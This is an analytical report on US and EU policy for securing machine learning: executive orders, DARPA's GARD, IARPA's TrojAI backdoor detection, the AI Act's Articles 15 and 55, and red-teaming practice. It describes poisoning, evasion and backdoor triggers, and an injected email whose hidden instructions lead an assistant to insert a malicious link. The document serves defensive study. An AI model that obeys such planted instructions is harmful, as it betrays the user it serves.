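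The order affects some private companies indirectly. It applies to AI that contractors build for an agency's mission, including its training data, so an agency would need to ask its suppliers about poisoning and evasion to comply properly. The White House left it to the agencies to write these requirements into contracts.

The order doesn't apply to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or any national security system, though the department and the intelligence agencies had adopted their own ethical principles earlier in 2020. It also excludes AI research, as well as AI built into common commercial products such as word processors and map software. Security for those products, where most federal employees may come across machine learning, was still left to the vendor and to general rules on government computers.

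The White House did attach a timetable. Officials had 60 days to settle the format of an inventory of AI uses, and agencies then had 180 days to complete it. Within another 120 days, each agency had to plan how to bring any AI that broke the principles into line, or else retire it. It then had 180 days to carry out the plan. That adds up to

60 + 180 + 120 + 180 = 540 days,

or late May 2022 for an agency that used all the time allowed. At the last step, however, agencies only had to "strive" to carry out their plans, and they got no extra money for it.

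By late 2022, around 88% of the agencies that probably had to submit a regulatory plan under the 2019 order had failed to do so, and roughly half or more had not published an inventory under the 2020 order. Some may have made an inventory without publishing it. But a plan or an inventory is far easier to produce than a secure model, so it seems unlikely that many agencies that hadn't listed their AI were testing it against manipulation.

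Compliance improved later, under newer rules. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* counted 55 agencies that had published compliance plans or written determinations about their use of AI. Of the 24 agencies in the main group of large departments, 19 met the deadline and the other five were only weeks late. Agencies also had chief AI officers by then, and making a particular person responsible probably helped. Stanford HAI also found that the plans varied widely in detail. A published plan is little evidence of whether a model can withstand an attack.

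### GARD, the Pentagon's robustness program

The government's research programs were narrower than the executive orders, but they directly addressed attacks on machine learning. In February 2019, DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, announced a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign altered so that a model read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A self-driving car would accelerate through the sign, even though a person would still recognize it as a stop sign.

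DARPA asked for work on theory, algorithms and evaluation methods in its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*. Most defenses at the time protected against one known attack, and an attacker could get around them by choosing another. DARPA wanted defenses that work against broad classes of attack, first for images and then for video and audio. Intel led one of the teams, with the Georgia Institute of Technology, under a four-year contract that Intel described only as "multimillion-dollar".

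Evaluation was probably the most useful part of the GARD program. DARPA's web page for the program, *GARD*, criticizes common tests of robustness as too simple to be relevant to security. GARD researchers therefore built Armory, a shared testbed in which a team runs its defense through set scenarios. Other teams can repeat the same test, or change the scenario to see whether the defense still works. According to DARPA (2021), Armory was meant to check that a defense gives repeatable results across a range of attacks.

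GARD also produced APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches that an attacker can place in a real scene to fool an object detector. Google researchers contributed a set of "test dummies", each representing a common defense idea, so that other researchers could practice testing defenses. The dummies were a direct response to the poor testing that Carlini and colleagues had described.

Two of the four companies in the June 2020 passage, IBM and Google, did some of their work on securing machine learning with public support. Researchers from both took part in GARD, which also paid for further development of IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. An outsider who counts such tools as evidence of a company's investment should subtract the government's share, but DARPA hasn't published a breakdown that shows it.

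GARD wound down in fiscal 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for the program that year and nothing for 2025. The 2024 request was about 33 times the size of Microsoft's whole grant call, but equal to only about 3% of DARPA's average annual spending on its AI Next campaign. The agency had spent more than $2 billion on that campaign since 2018, or at least $330 million a year over six years.

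DARPA passed some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which spreads the use of AI through the Pentagon. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, told an audience in March 2024 that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise and physical attacks. DefenseScoop quotes no measurement from him, and DARPA's web page for GARD lists tools and datasets but no final scores. The natural measure would be the share of inputs that a model still labels correctly under attack. GARD's tools are good evidence that the government carried out its promise to fund research, but without that measure from before and after the defenses were applied, they are much weaker evidence that any military system became harder to fool.

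A year after the handover, DARPA was still unsure how serious the threat was in practice. In a presentation on its next program, SABER, it told prospective contractors that nobody had demonstrated such attacks "in operational settings" (DARPA, 2025). It presumably meant military operations, since researchers had already fooled a Tesla on the road and a commercial email filter. DARPA planned for SABER to build an AI red team, to serve as a model, that would keep adding new attacks and combine them with hacking, physical tampering and electronic warfare.

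### TrojAI, the search for hidden backdoors

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a program called TrojAI in 2019 to address the risk that a trained model an agency downloads or buys has a backdoor, also known as a Trojan. Such a model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that only the attacker knows, such as a small sticker on a traffic sign, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. Ordinary testing will usually miss the backdoor because the test data doesn't contain the trigger.

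The aim was to build detectors that inspect a finished model and estimate whether it has a backdoor. A detector can search for an input pattern that reliably switches the model to a particular answer, or look for unusual statistics in the model's weights.

NIST ran the tests. Research teams received collections of models, each labeled as clean or backdoored. They then submitted detectors, which NIST ran on models the teams had not seen. Early rounds used image classifiers trained on artificial traffic signs, and later rounds added models that process language.

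For each hidden model, a detector gave a probability *p* that the model contained a backdoor. One of the main scores was cross-entropy, the average over all the models of

−ln(*p*) if the model had a backdoor, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it was clean.

A lower score is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and gives no information about which models have backdoors. A detector that gives a clean model a 99% chance of having a backdoor scores −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, on that model. The measure therefore penalizes confident mistakes heavily, which is sensible if officials will rely on the answer to decide whether to use a model.

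TrojAI produced something close to the kind of evidence that a commitment should produce. An independent body held the test models, ran the detectors itself and published the scores on a leaderboard. GARD gave outsiders tools for running their own tests, while TrojAI let them compare the results of competing teams. However, the organizers planted the backdoors themselves, so a good score shows only that a detector finds backdoors like those, and a real attacker would try to make a different kind.

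### NIST's vocabulary and the commission's warning

NIST also proposed a common vocabulary for adversarial machine learning. In October 2019 it published a draft taxonomy, NISTIR 8269, which sorted the field into attacks, defenses and consequences. The draft appeared within weeks of the Microsoft and Harvard list of failure modes and had much the same purpose, but NIST wrote for government and industry generally. Nobody had to use the terms, because NIST doesn't regulate companies.

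NIST replaced that draft with a new series, NIST AI 100-2, rather than finalizing it under the same number. The first edition came out in January 2024, more than four years after the draft, and the second is the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. Both editions classify attacks by the attacker's aims, abilities and knowledge, and treat generative systems separately from predictive ones.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 as a temporary body to advise on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission found that developers had mostly treated the protection of AI systems as an afterthought and that research on the subject was underfunded.

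The commission also said that attacks were already happening. In a statement quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, it said that companies and researchers had "documented attacks" involving evasion, poisoning, the copying of models and ordinary software flaws. Part of its evidence for neglect came from Microsoft's interviews with 28 organizations. That is a small sample for a conclusion about a whole industry, and Microsoft was one of the companies with a seat on the commission, but no better sample was available.

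The commission wanted government agencies to adopt a framework for analyzing threats to their machine learning systems. It also recommended dedicated red teams to attack the AI used in defense and intelligence. But it wanted the Defense Department to encourage its offices to adopt commercial AI for business processes, too. These recommendations conflict unless someone checks the commercial products first. David van Weel of NATO told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Western militaries risked unforeseen consequences by adopting AI made for the commercial sector.

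Congress took up some of the commission's advice in a December 2022 law. The text, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the director of OMB to "consider" the commission's recommended practices and the principles of Executive Order 13960 when writing guidance on the government's use of AI, so OMB could comply without adopting any of them. The recommendation on red teams had more visible results. The Pentagon formed a red team for machine learning, and DARPA later planned the one in SABER.

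### The case for a light approach, and the reply

Vought justified asking so little of companies by arguing that regulators should not "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". He argued that holding AI to an impossibly high standard would deprive society of AI's benefits and could cause the United States to lose its lead. Regulators were to compare an AI system with whatever it replaces, so the rules should presumably allow a system that makes an activity safer than before, even if it sometimes fails. OMB also expected rigid technical requirements to go out of date because AI was changing so fast.

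What researchers knew in 2020 supports part of this argument. No known defense worked against every attack, so a rule that required models to resist all of them would have amounted to a ban. Regulation could also have targeted the wrong thing. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, later concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic papers imply. These attacks require a lot of knowledge about the target, and an enemy often has cheaper methods that work better. Combining several kinds of sensor reduces the risk further.

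The main objection is that making security a priority without requiring it leaves security to the vendors. A vendor knows how it trained and tested a model, while a buyer usually can't tell whether the model has a backdoor or how easily someone could copy it. If buyers can't recognize a more secure product, they won't pay extra for one, and the vendor has less reason to build it. In the technical appendix to OMB's own guidance, Vought lists "asymmetric information", where one side of a deal knows much more than the other, among the market failures that can justify regulation.

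The comparison with existing systems also works less well for attacks than for accidents. Suppose a driver-assistance system has half as many crashes as human drivers in ordinary use. That is a strong reason to allow it, but the figure comes from roads where nobody was trying to cause a crash. An attacker looks for the rare situation in which the system fails and produces it on purpose, perhaps for many cars at once. A regulator who looked only at average performance could approve a system that is safer than a human driver in ordinary use but easy to sabotage.

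Agencies could have required companies in sensitive industries to report successful attacks on their models, or to tell customers whether anyone had tested a product against evasion and poisoning. Neither requirement would have dictated how to build a model or depended on solving the technical problem, and both would have given regulators the evidence they lacked. OMB itself counted mandatory disclosure among the less burdensome kinds of regulation. It was probably right to avoid detailed technical rules in 2020, but that doesn't explain why it didn't ask agencies to find out what was happening.

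### What is still in force in late 2026

The two executive orders have lasted longer than most of the other texts. President Biden left both in place, and President Trump, who signed them, returned to office in 2025.

| Text or program | Whom it bound | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 (2019) | Federal agencies | Apparently in force, with its deadlines long past |
| Draft OMB memo (January 2020) | Nobody | Replaced by M-21-06 |
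| OMB memo M-21-06 (November 2020) | Agencies that regulate private AI | Apparently never withdrawn |
| Executive Order 13960 (2020) | Civilian agencies, for their own AI | Apparently in force, alongside newer OMB rules |
| GARD and TrojAI | Research teams under contract | Ended |
| NISTIR 8269 (draft, 2019) | Nobody | Superseded by NIST AI 100-2 |
| Security commission's report (2021) | Nobody | Commission dissolved in 2021; OMB must consider some of its advice |

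The government went further in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, along with the steps they took to protect model weights from theft. Only a few companies were large enough for this requirement to apply. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policies, now lists it as defunct under the title *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

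President Trump's later orders make the 2020 memo's case against regulation in much stronger language. In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he described the revoked policy as an attempt to "paralyze this industry" and repeated his instruction to remove barriers to American leadership. Since then, the government has mostly relied on voluntary agreements to get what it wants from AI companies, including agreements on testing and the White House accord of September 2026.

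The government has kept adding rules for its own use of AI. Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* describes memo M-25-21 of April 2025, which sets requirements for how agencies develop, use and buy AI. It replaced the 2024 memo that required the compliance plans Stanford HAI had counted. In December 2025 OMB added requirements for agencies that buy language models, which the Atlantic Council lists under procurement and transparency. The December memo's title refers to "unbiased AI principles", so it mainly addresses the models' outputs rather than their security against attack.

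The most recent instruction on security is an executive order from June 2026. It directs agencies to give priority to the cyber defense of military, national security and civilian government systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Unlike Executive Order 13960, it covers the military. Better defenses for these systems should make it harder to steal or tamper with the models that run on them, but they won't stop someone who fools a model through the inputs it is supposed to accept.

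## What the European Union promised, and how it became law

The European text cited in the June 2020 passage was not binding, whereas President Trump's orders bound US federal agencies. By 2024 the EU had passed a law that requires companies to protect some AI systems against poisoning and evasion, with fines for those that fail to. As of December 2026, the article that names those attacks still doesn't apply.

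### The Ethics Guidelines and their checklist

In June 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group presented its ethics guidelines on April 8, 2019, after a consultation on a draft drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The experts wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and translated these aims into seven requirements. The second requirement, technical robustness and safety, includes resilience to attack. The guidelines mention attacks on the data, the model and the underlying hardware and software.

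The last chapter turned the requirements into questions that a company could ask about its own system. The Commission piloted this list from June 26 to December 1, 2019, with fifty in-depth interviews and two public questionnaires. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. The final version appeared on July 17, 2020, so the "checklists" in the June 2020 passage must have been the earlier ones.

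It is doubtful that any of this was an EU commitment. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) carries a notice that its contents are the group's sole responsibility and don't reflect an official position of the Commission. The Commission had publicly welcomed the group's 2019 guidelines, but that did not amount to a promise to enforce them.

### What a "yes" would prove

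ALTAI has six main questions on resilience to attack and security. The first asks whether faults, attacks or misuse could make the system do damage, which helps a company decide how seriously to take the other five.

| Question | What a "yes" shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system certified for cybersecurity, or does it meet a security standard? | Someone compared it with a written standard | Whether the standard covers attacks on models |
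| Did you assess possible attacks, such as poisoning, evasion and inversion? | The company thought about them | What it concluded |
| Did you take measures to secure the system over its lifecycle? | At least one measure exists | Whether the measure works |
| Did you red-team or penetration-test the system? | A test took place | Who attacked, how hard, and what they found |
| Did you tell users how long security updates will last? | Users have a date | Whether updates include retraining the model |

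The certification question gives as its example a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, but the EU had not yet adopted any such scheme. It adopted the first in January 2024, and that scheme covers information technology products in general.

The experts also described model inversion inconsistently. In the question, they explain it as inferring "the model parameters", which is closer to model stealing, but in the glossary of the same document they correctly define it as inferring information about the training data. A company could therefore answer "yes" because it had protected its model from copying, even if its customers' records were still exposed.

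Nobody collected companies' answers to ALTAI, so the EU could not use them to learn how many companies had tested their models or which attacks worried them. The web version produces a chart and some recommendations, and the Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI* states that these results are confidential and available only to the user. The experts did not guarantee that a system assessed with the list met the seven requirements.

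### A spam filter company answers the questions

Suppose a company sells a spam filter to other businesses and retrains it every week on messages that employees have marked as "spam" or "not spam". An engineer reads the question on poisoning and realizes that an attacker who controls enough accounts could mark spam as "not spam". The company then accepts at most 10 reports per account each week. It can now truthfully answer that it has considered poisoning and taken measures against it.

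Now suppose an attacker controls 300 accounts. They can still submit

300 × 10 = 3,000 reports a week.

If the filter learns from 100,000 reports a week, the attacker's 3,000 reports are only 3% of the data. But the attacker may care about just one kind of message, such as fake invoices with a particular wording. If honest users submit 50 reports a week about these messages, the attacker's reports outnumber theirs 60 to 1. The filter may well learn to let the fake invoices through while its overall accuracy barely changes. The company would have to run the attack against a copy of its own filter to discover this, but it can answer "yes" on the list without doing so.

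To test for evasion, the company hires testers to rewrite 1,000 spam messages that the filter normally blocks. The company can answer "yes" to "Did you red-team/pentest the system?" whether 40 of the rewritten messages get through or 900.

The glossary adds slightly to the problem by defining evasion as an input that seems normal to a human but that the model misclassifies, with altered pixels as the typical example. A company that took this definition literally might test only subtle changes and miss the odd spellings and stray symbols that spammers use.

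The exercise would still have been worth an afternoon's work, because before it the company had no limit on reports and had never attacked its own filter. ALTAI, much like Microsoft's 2019 review questions, was useful for prompting people to think about these attacks if they hadn't already, but a company's answers to it are almost worthless as evidence for anyone else.

### The White Paper and ENISA's threat landscape

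The Commission was already considering binding rules before the final checklist came out. In its White Paper on AI of February 2020, a set of proposals for public discussion, it suggested mandatory requirements for "high-risk" applications. An application would generally count as high-risk if both its sector, such as health care or transport, and its particular use made serious harm likely. Such systems would have to withstand open attacks and subtler attempts to manipulate their data or algorithms, and they would have to pass a check before going on sale. For all other applications, including our spam filter, the Commission suggested a voluntary label.

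ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published its threat landscape for AI in December 2020. The report listed what an attacker might target, and how, at each stage of a system's life, from collecting data to maintaining the finished model. This was far more detailed than ALTAI's three named attacks. ENISA wanted a common vocabulary for these threats, and security measures chosen to fit the risks in each sector. The report imposed no duties on companies, but it gave lawmakers and engineers a much better description of the problem than they had in 2019.

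The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The way these texts describe attacks became more specific over the years:

| Text | Attacks it mentions | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics Guidelines, April 2019 | Data poisoning, model leakage, attacks on infrastructure | No |
| White Paper, February 2020 | Open attacks and subtler manipulation of data or algorithms | No |
| ALTAI, July 2020 | Data poisoning, evasion, model inversion | No |
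| Proposed AI Act, April 2021 | Data poisoning, adversarial examples, model flaws | Not yet |
| Final AI Act, 2024 | The same, plus model poisoning and confidentiality attacks | Yes, from the dates below |

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assists in surgery. Article 15 requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Companies that breach these requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms.

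Article 15 separates accidents from attacks. Its fourth paragraph deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and its fifth requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's output can change unexpectedly for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons, and that the cause may lie in the model, its inputs or its training data.

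According to the full text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which is tampering with pre-trained components that the developer builds on
- adversarial examples, or evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The article covers most of the attacks known in 2020. Model poisoning is a form of supply-chain attack, and "confidentiality attacks" presumably include model inversion, membership inference and model stealing. Indirect prompt injection could count as an input designed to make the model make a mistake, though the article doesn't mention it.

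The phrase "unauthorised third party" weakens the wording. Most attacks in the 2019 taxonomy need no unauthorized access, so a company could argue that the phrase does not cover a paying customer who copies its model. That argument would probably fail, because lawmakers named evasion and confidentiality attacks in the same paragraph, but no court seems to have settled the question.

The words "appropriate" and "where appropriate" matter more, because a company and a regulator can read them very differently and the article contains no number that would settle the dispute. Some flexibility is unavoidable while no defense stops every attack. The article's second paragraph requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other measures of performance. Until such benchmarks exist, a company has to persuade the authorities that its own tests were good enough.

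Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. A spam filter isn't one, so our company would have no duties under it. Cars are on a separate list of products with their own safety laws, and Article 15's requirements will apply to them only as the EU adds those requirements to the safety laws. A carmaker whose car was misled by road stickers, as a Tesla was in 2019, would therefore not be directly in breach of Article 15. In 2026 the EU moved machinery to the same list.

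### The most capable models and the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses this risk.

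Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. *Article 55* also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

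These duties only partly overlap with the subject of the 2020 commitments. The adversarial testing is meant to find and reduce systemic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon. A developer could do that thoroughly and learn little about whether a bank's chatbot, built on the same model, leaks customer records. Still, this is a legal duty to red-team and keep a record, which no company had in 2020.

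In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must still obey Article 55 and show their compliance another way. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies its safety and security chapter only to models with systemic risk, not to the AI systems that other companies build on them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

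The security part mainly concerns theft. Signatories must protect the model and its infrastructure from unauthorized access, release and theft throughout the model's lifecycle, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Each developer must state which attackers its defenses should stop, including outside criminals and its own employees, and choose measures to match. A model is exempt if a more capable one is available for anyone to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. These measures protect the model's weights but do much less to prevent model stealing through queries.

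The code also sets deadlines for incident reports. The law firm BCLP lists two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Article 55 itself requires only reporting "without undue delay".

Google, Microsoft and IBM, three of the four companies in the June 2020 passage, signed the code in 2025. Meta, the fourth, refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The signatories' commitment is far more specific than anything they published in 2020, but it covers only their most capable models, and IBM may not have a model above the threshold.

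### Which duties apply in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to start.

| Duty | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55, for models with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | Applies; the Commission can enforce it since August 2, 2026 |
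| Article 15, for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| Article 15, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting exploited vulnerabilities | September 11, 2026 | Applies |
| Cyber Resilience Act: other security requirements | December 11, 2027 | Not yet |

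The postponement is 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products. It did not change the rules for general-purpose models. During the first year of those rules, the Commission couldn't demand information, request access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That grace period has ended, but developers still have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

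For high-risk systems, the delay will often be longer than the table shows. A company that sells even one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could stay on the market for years without ever having to comply with Article 15. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if nobody has changed them. The exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid redesigning an old system, even when the best fix for a weak model may be to replace it.

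The EU attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards, which are supposed to define "appropriate" in terms an engineer can test. European standards bodies write these harmonized standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirement it covers. The Commission originally wanted the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. In July 2026 lawmakers still described them as delayed, along with other guidance and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. As of December 2026, there appears to be no harmonized standard for the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

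Companies can use a general standard on securing AI models and systems that ETSI, one of the European standards bodies, published around the start of 2026. But following it doesn't give them the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonized standard would.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice president responsible for technology, denied that the EU was backing down. In TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, she said the Commission wanted standards and guidelines in place before the rules took effect. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich considered the delay inevitable because companies could hardly have met the August 2026 date, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels had only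 given itself more time. Raposo objects that the act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could also argue that the EU only gave itself more time, since it set new dates without settling what "appropriate" security means.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and products that contain models

The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law from 2024, covers hardware and software sold in the EU, whether or not it uses AI. Its reporting duty may matter more for everyday machine learning than Article 15, because the duty isn't limited to high-risk systems.

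A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours to ENISA and a national response team. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The duty also covers products that were already on the market.

The law again applies to our spam filter company, provided it sells the filter as software that customers install. If criminals had planted a backdoor in a language model that the company downloaded and built into the filter, and were using it to deliver malware, the company would clearly have to report it. It is harder to tell whether the company would have to report evasion. The act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and a model's tendency to misread certain messages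 seems to fit. But spammers get messages past every filter every day, and the authorities can't want a report about each one. It might be sensible to require a report only when a repeatable method defeats the filter across many customers, but the act doesn't set that threshold.

The duty also starts only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, so a company needn't report a weakness that a friendly researcher demonstrates. The act generally excludes services that people use only through a website, including many chatbots, but it does cover remote processing that a product needs to work, such as a cloud model behind a home camera's face recognition.

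The overlap between the two laws could also weaken Article 15. Under the omnibus, a high-risk system that satisfies the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, so companies do not have to prove the same thing twice. However, the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements cover digital products in general, and it mentions data poisoning and adversarial attacks only in its introductory explanations, which guide interpretation but impose no duties. If assessors look mainly for outdated libraries and weak passwords, a system could pass even though its model is easy to fool.

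### Did the soft guidance prepare the law or delay it?

When the guidelines came out in April 2019, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called them "ethics washing" and argued that industry cultivates ethical debates to delay effective regulation. Companies were well represented in the group, and a confidential self-assessment with no consequences suited them.

The dates only partly support this argument. About 24 months passed between the guidelines and the Commission's proposal for a law. The EU then took 39 months to negotiate the law and bring it into force, and companies will have had another 40 months before Article 15 first applies. So the soft period makes up less than a quarter of the total, and the Commission would have needed part of it anyway to consult the public and draft the text. The negotiations and the late standards added much more time.

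Decent evidence also suggests that the guidance helped shape the law. Several of the seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and robustness, became legal duties for high-risk systems. In its White Paper, the Commission used feedback from the pilot to identify requirements that existing laws in many sectors did not specifically cover, but security was not among the main gaps it named. On attacks against models, mostly vocabulary carried over from the guidance, and lawmakers could have found terms such as "data poisoning" in textbooks on the subject.

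The preparation argument is therefore stronger for the AI Act as a whole than for Article 15. In 2019 and 2020 the EU asked companies whether they had considered attacks. It could also have asked a sample of them to attack their own systems and share the results in confidence. Fifty companies had already agreed to in-depth interviews. Even rough figures on how often spam filters, face recognition systems and credit models failed under attack would have given the standards bodies a starting point several years before they had to decide what "appropriate" means.

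## Checking whether red teaming took place, and against what

A company can truthfully answer "yes" to the EU checklist's question about red teaming whether it tested for an afternoon or a year. An outsider can tell the difference only from the records, so it helps to know how a test proceeds and what records each stage should produce.

### How a test proceeds

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest public accounts of AI red teaming, based on the work of Microsoft's AI red team. In one of its examples, a scammer sends a user an email containing hidden instructions. The user's AI assistant follows them when summarizing the email and puts a malicious link in the summary.

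Microsoft's team starts from the harm and works backward to the attacks that could cause it. For the email assistant, the harm might be stolen data or malware on the user's computer. What the team tests depends on what the system can do and where people use it. Testing disguised instructions on a model that can't decode them would waste time. A model used to summarize patient records deserves more attention than the same model used to help write short stories.

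Next, the testers decide what the attacker can know and access. The scammer can send email but can't read the model's weights or change the assistant's settings. Testers who give themselves more access than that may find attacks no real scammer could carry out, though withstanding those attacks is stronger evidence that the system is secure. A good result is only weak evidence if the testers use less than the scammer would have, for instance by never looking at how the assistant replied to earlier attempts.

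The testers then attack the system. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work as well as those that use a model's internals to calculate the most damaging change, and most commercial systems don't expose those internals. They cite a study of 100 phishing pages that had got past a detector, in which the scammers had used tricks such as cropping an image or stretching a logo. Microsoft's testers also attack the product as a whole. In one operation, they began by finding out how the product worked inside and ended by running code that extracted private user data, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

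Measuring success is harder than with ordinary software because a model can respond differently to the same input. To check an image generator for gender stereotypes, Microsoft's team sent each prompt 50 times and labeled the pictures by hand. The team also wrote PyRIT, a free program that generates attacks and scores the responses automatically. Automatic scoring works for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but the team still needs experts to judge answers about subjects like cybersecurity.

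The number of attempts matters a great deal. Suppose a red team makes 200 attempts of one kind on the email assistant, and they all fail. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the probability of 200 failures in a row would be

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰,

which is about 5% when *p* is 1.5%. By the usual statistical standard, then, the test rules out only success rates above about 1.5%. A scammer whose attempts worked 1.5% of the time and who sent 50 messages would get through at least once with probability

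1 − 0.985⁵⁰ ≈ 0.53.

So a scammer could still succeed more often than not against a system with a perfect score over 200 attempts. The calculation also ignores that a real attacker would change methods after each failure.

Finally, the testers report the weaknesses they found, someone fixes them, and the testers attack again. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for addressing them. For its Phi-3 language models, Microsoft repeated rounds of attack and repair until the models withstood a wide range of attacks. One round is rarely enough, because a fix can introduce a new weakness or stop only the exact attack in the report.

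| Stage | Record it should leave |
|---|---|
| Choose the harm | The system and version tested, the harms considered, and those left out |
| Set the attacker's limits | What the attacker could know, touch and spend |
| Attack | Who attacked, for how long, and with which kinds of methods |
| Measure success | Attempts and successes for each method, and who or what judged them |
| Report | The date, the severity and the person who received the report |
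| Fix | The change made, or the name of whoever decided to accept the risk |
| Test again | New success rates for the old attack and for variations on it |

A company could share the dates, counts and outcomes of its red teaming without publishing a working attack, because it can leave out the details an attacker would need.

### Facebook's red team and the nudity filter

Besides anticipating deepfakes, Facebook's AI red team tested the company's own models. According to *Stefan Hermanek*, a speaker biography from RSA Conference, the team's product manager worked on measuring and improving the "adversarial robustness" of Facebook's integrity systems, which find forbidden posts. He also led an event where the company met red teamers from other firms and universities. Shrivastava (2023), in *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers*, dates the team to 2019 and mentions its "risk-a-thons",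 where people tried to get past the content filters. That is much better evidence for the claim in the June 2020 passage than the news report cited in its footnote.

Users had already shown why the filters needed testing. In 2019, people on Instagram, which Facebook owns, evaded the automatic filter for nude photos by laying plainly visible dots or a grid over the skin, according to The Hustle's *Facebook’s plan to crack down on porn*.

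After Facebook noticed, users switched to other shapes and patterns. The company had apparently dealt with the dots but not with the general weakness that a visible pattern over the skin could confuse the model. If asked at that point, Facebook could have truthfully said that it had fixed the reported problem.

It would have been better to ask how the repaired filter did on patterns that the engineers hadn't used in repairing it. Suppose they retrain the filter on photos with dots and grids, and it catches 95% of those but only 40% of photos with stripes. The 40% is closer to what the next user with a drawing app will encounter, though the 95% does show that the engineers did some work. The testers therefore need to withhold some patterns from the engineers until the repair is finished.

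The Hustle describes Facebook's red team as looking for "patterns of failure", while other companies' hackers look for individual bugs. It also mentions that mixing several languages in one post could confuse the hate-speech detector. Such weaknesses also have to be fixed after they are found, but Facebook published no list of the ones it found with the dates it fixed them.

### What the deepfake contest measured

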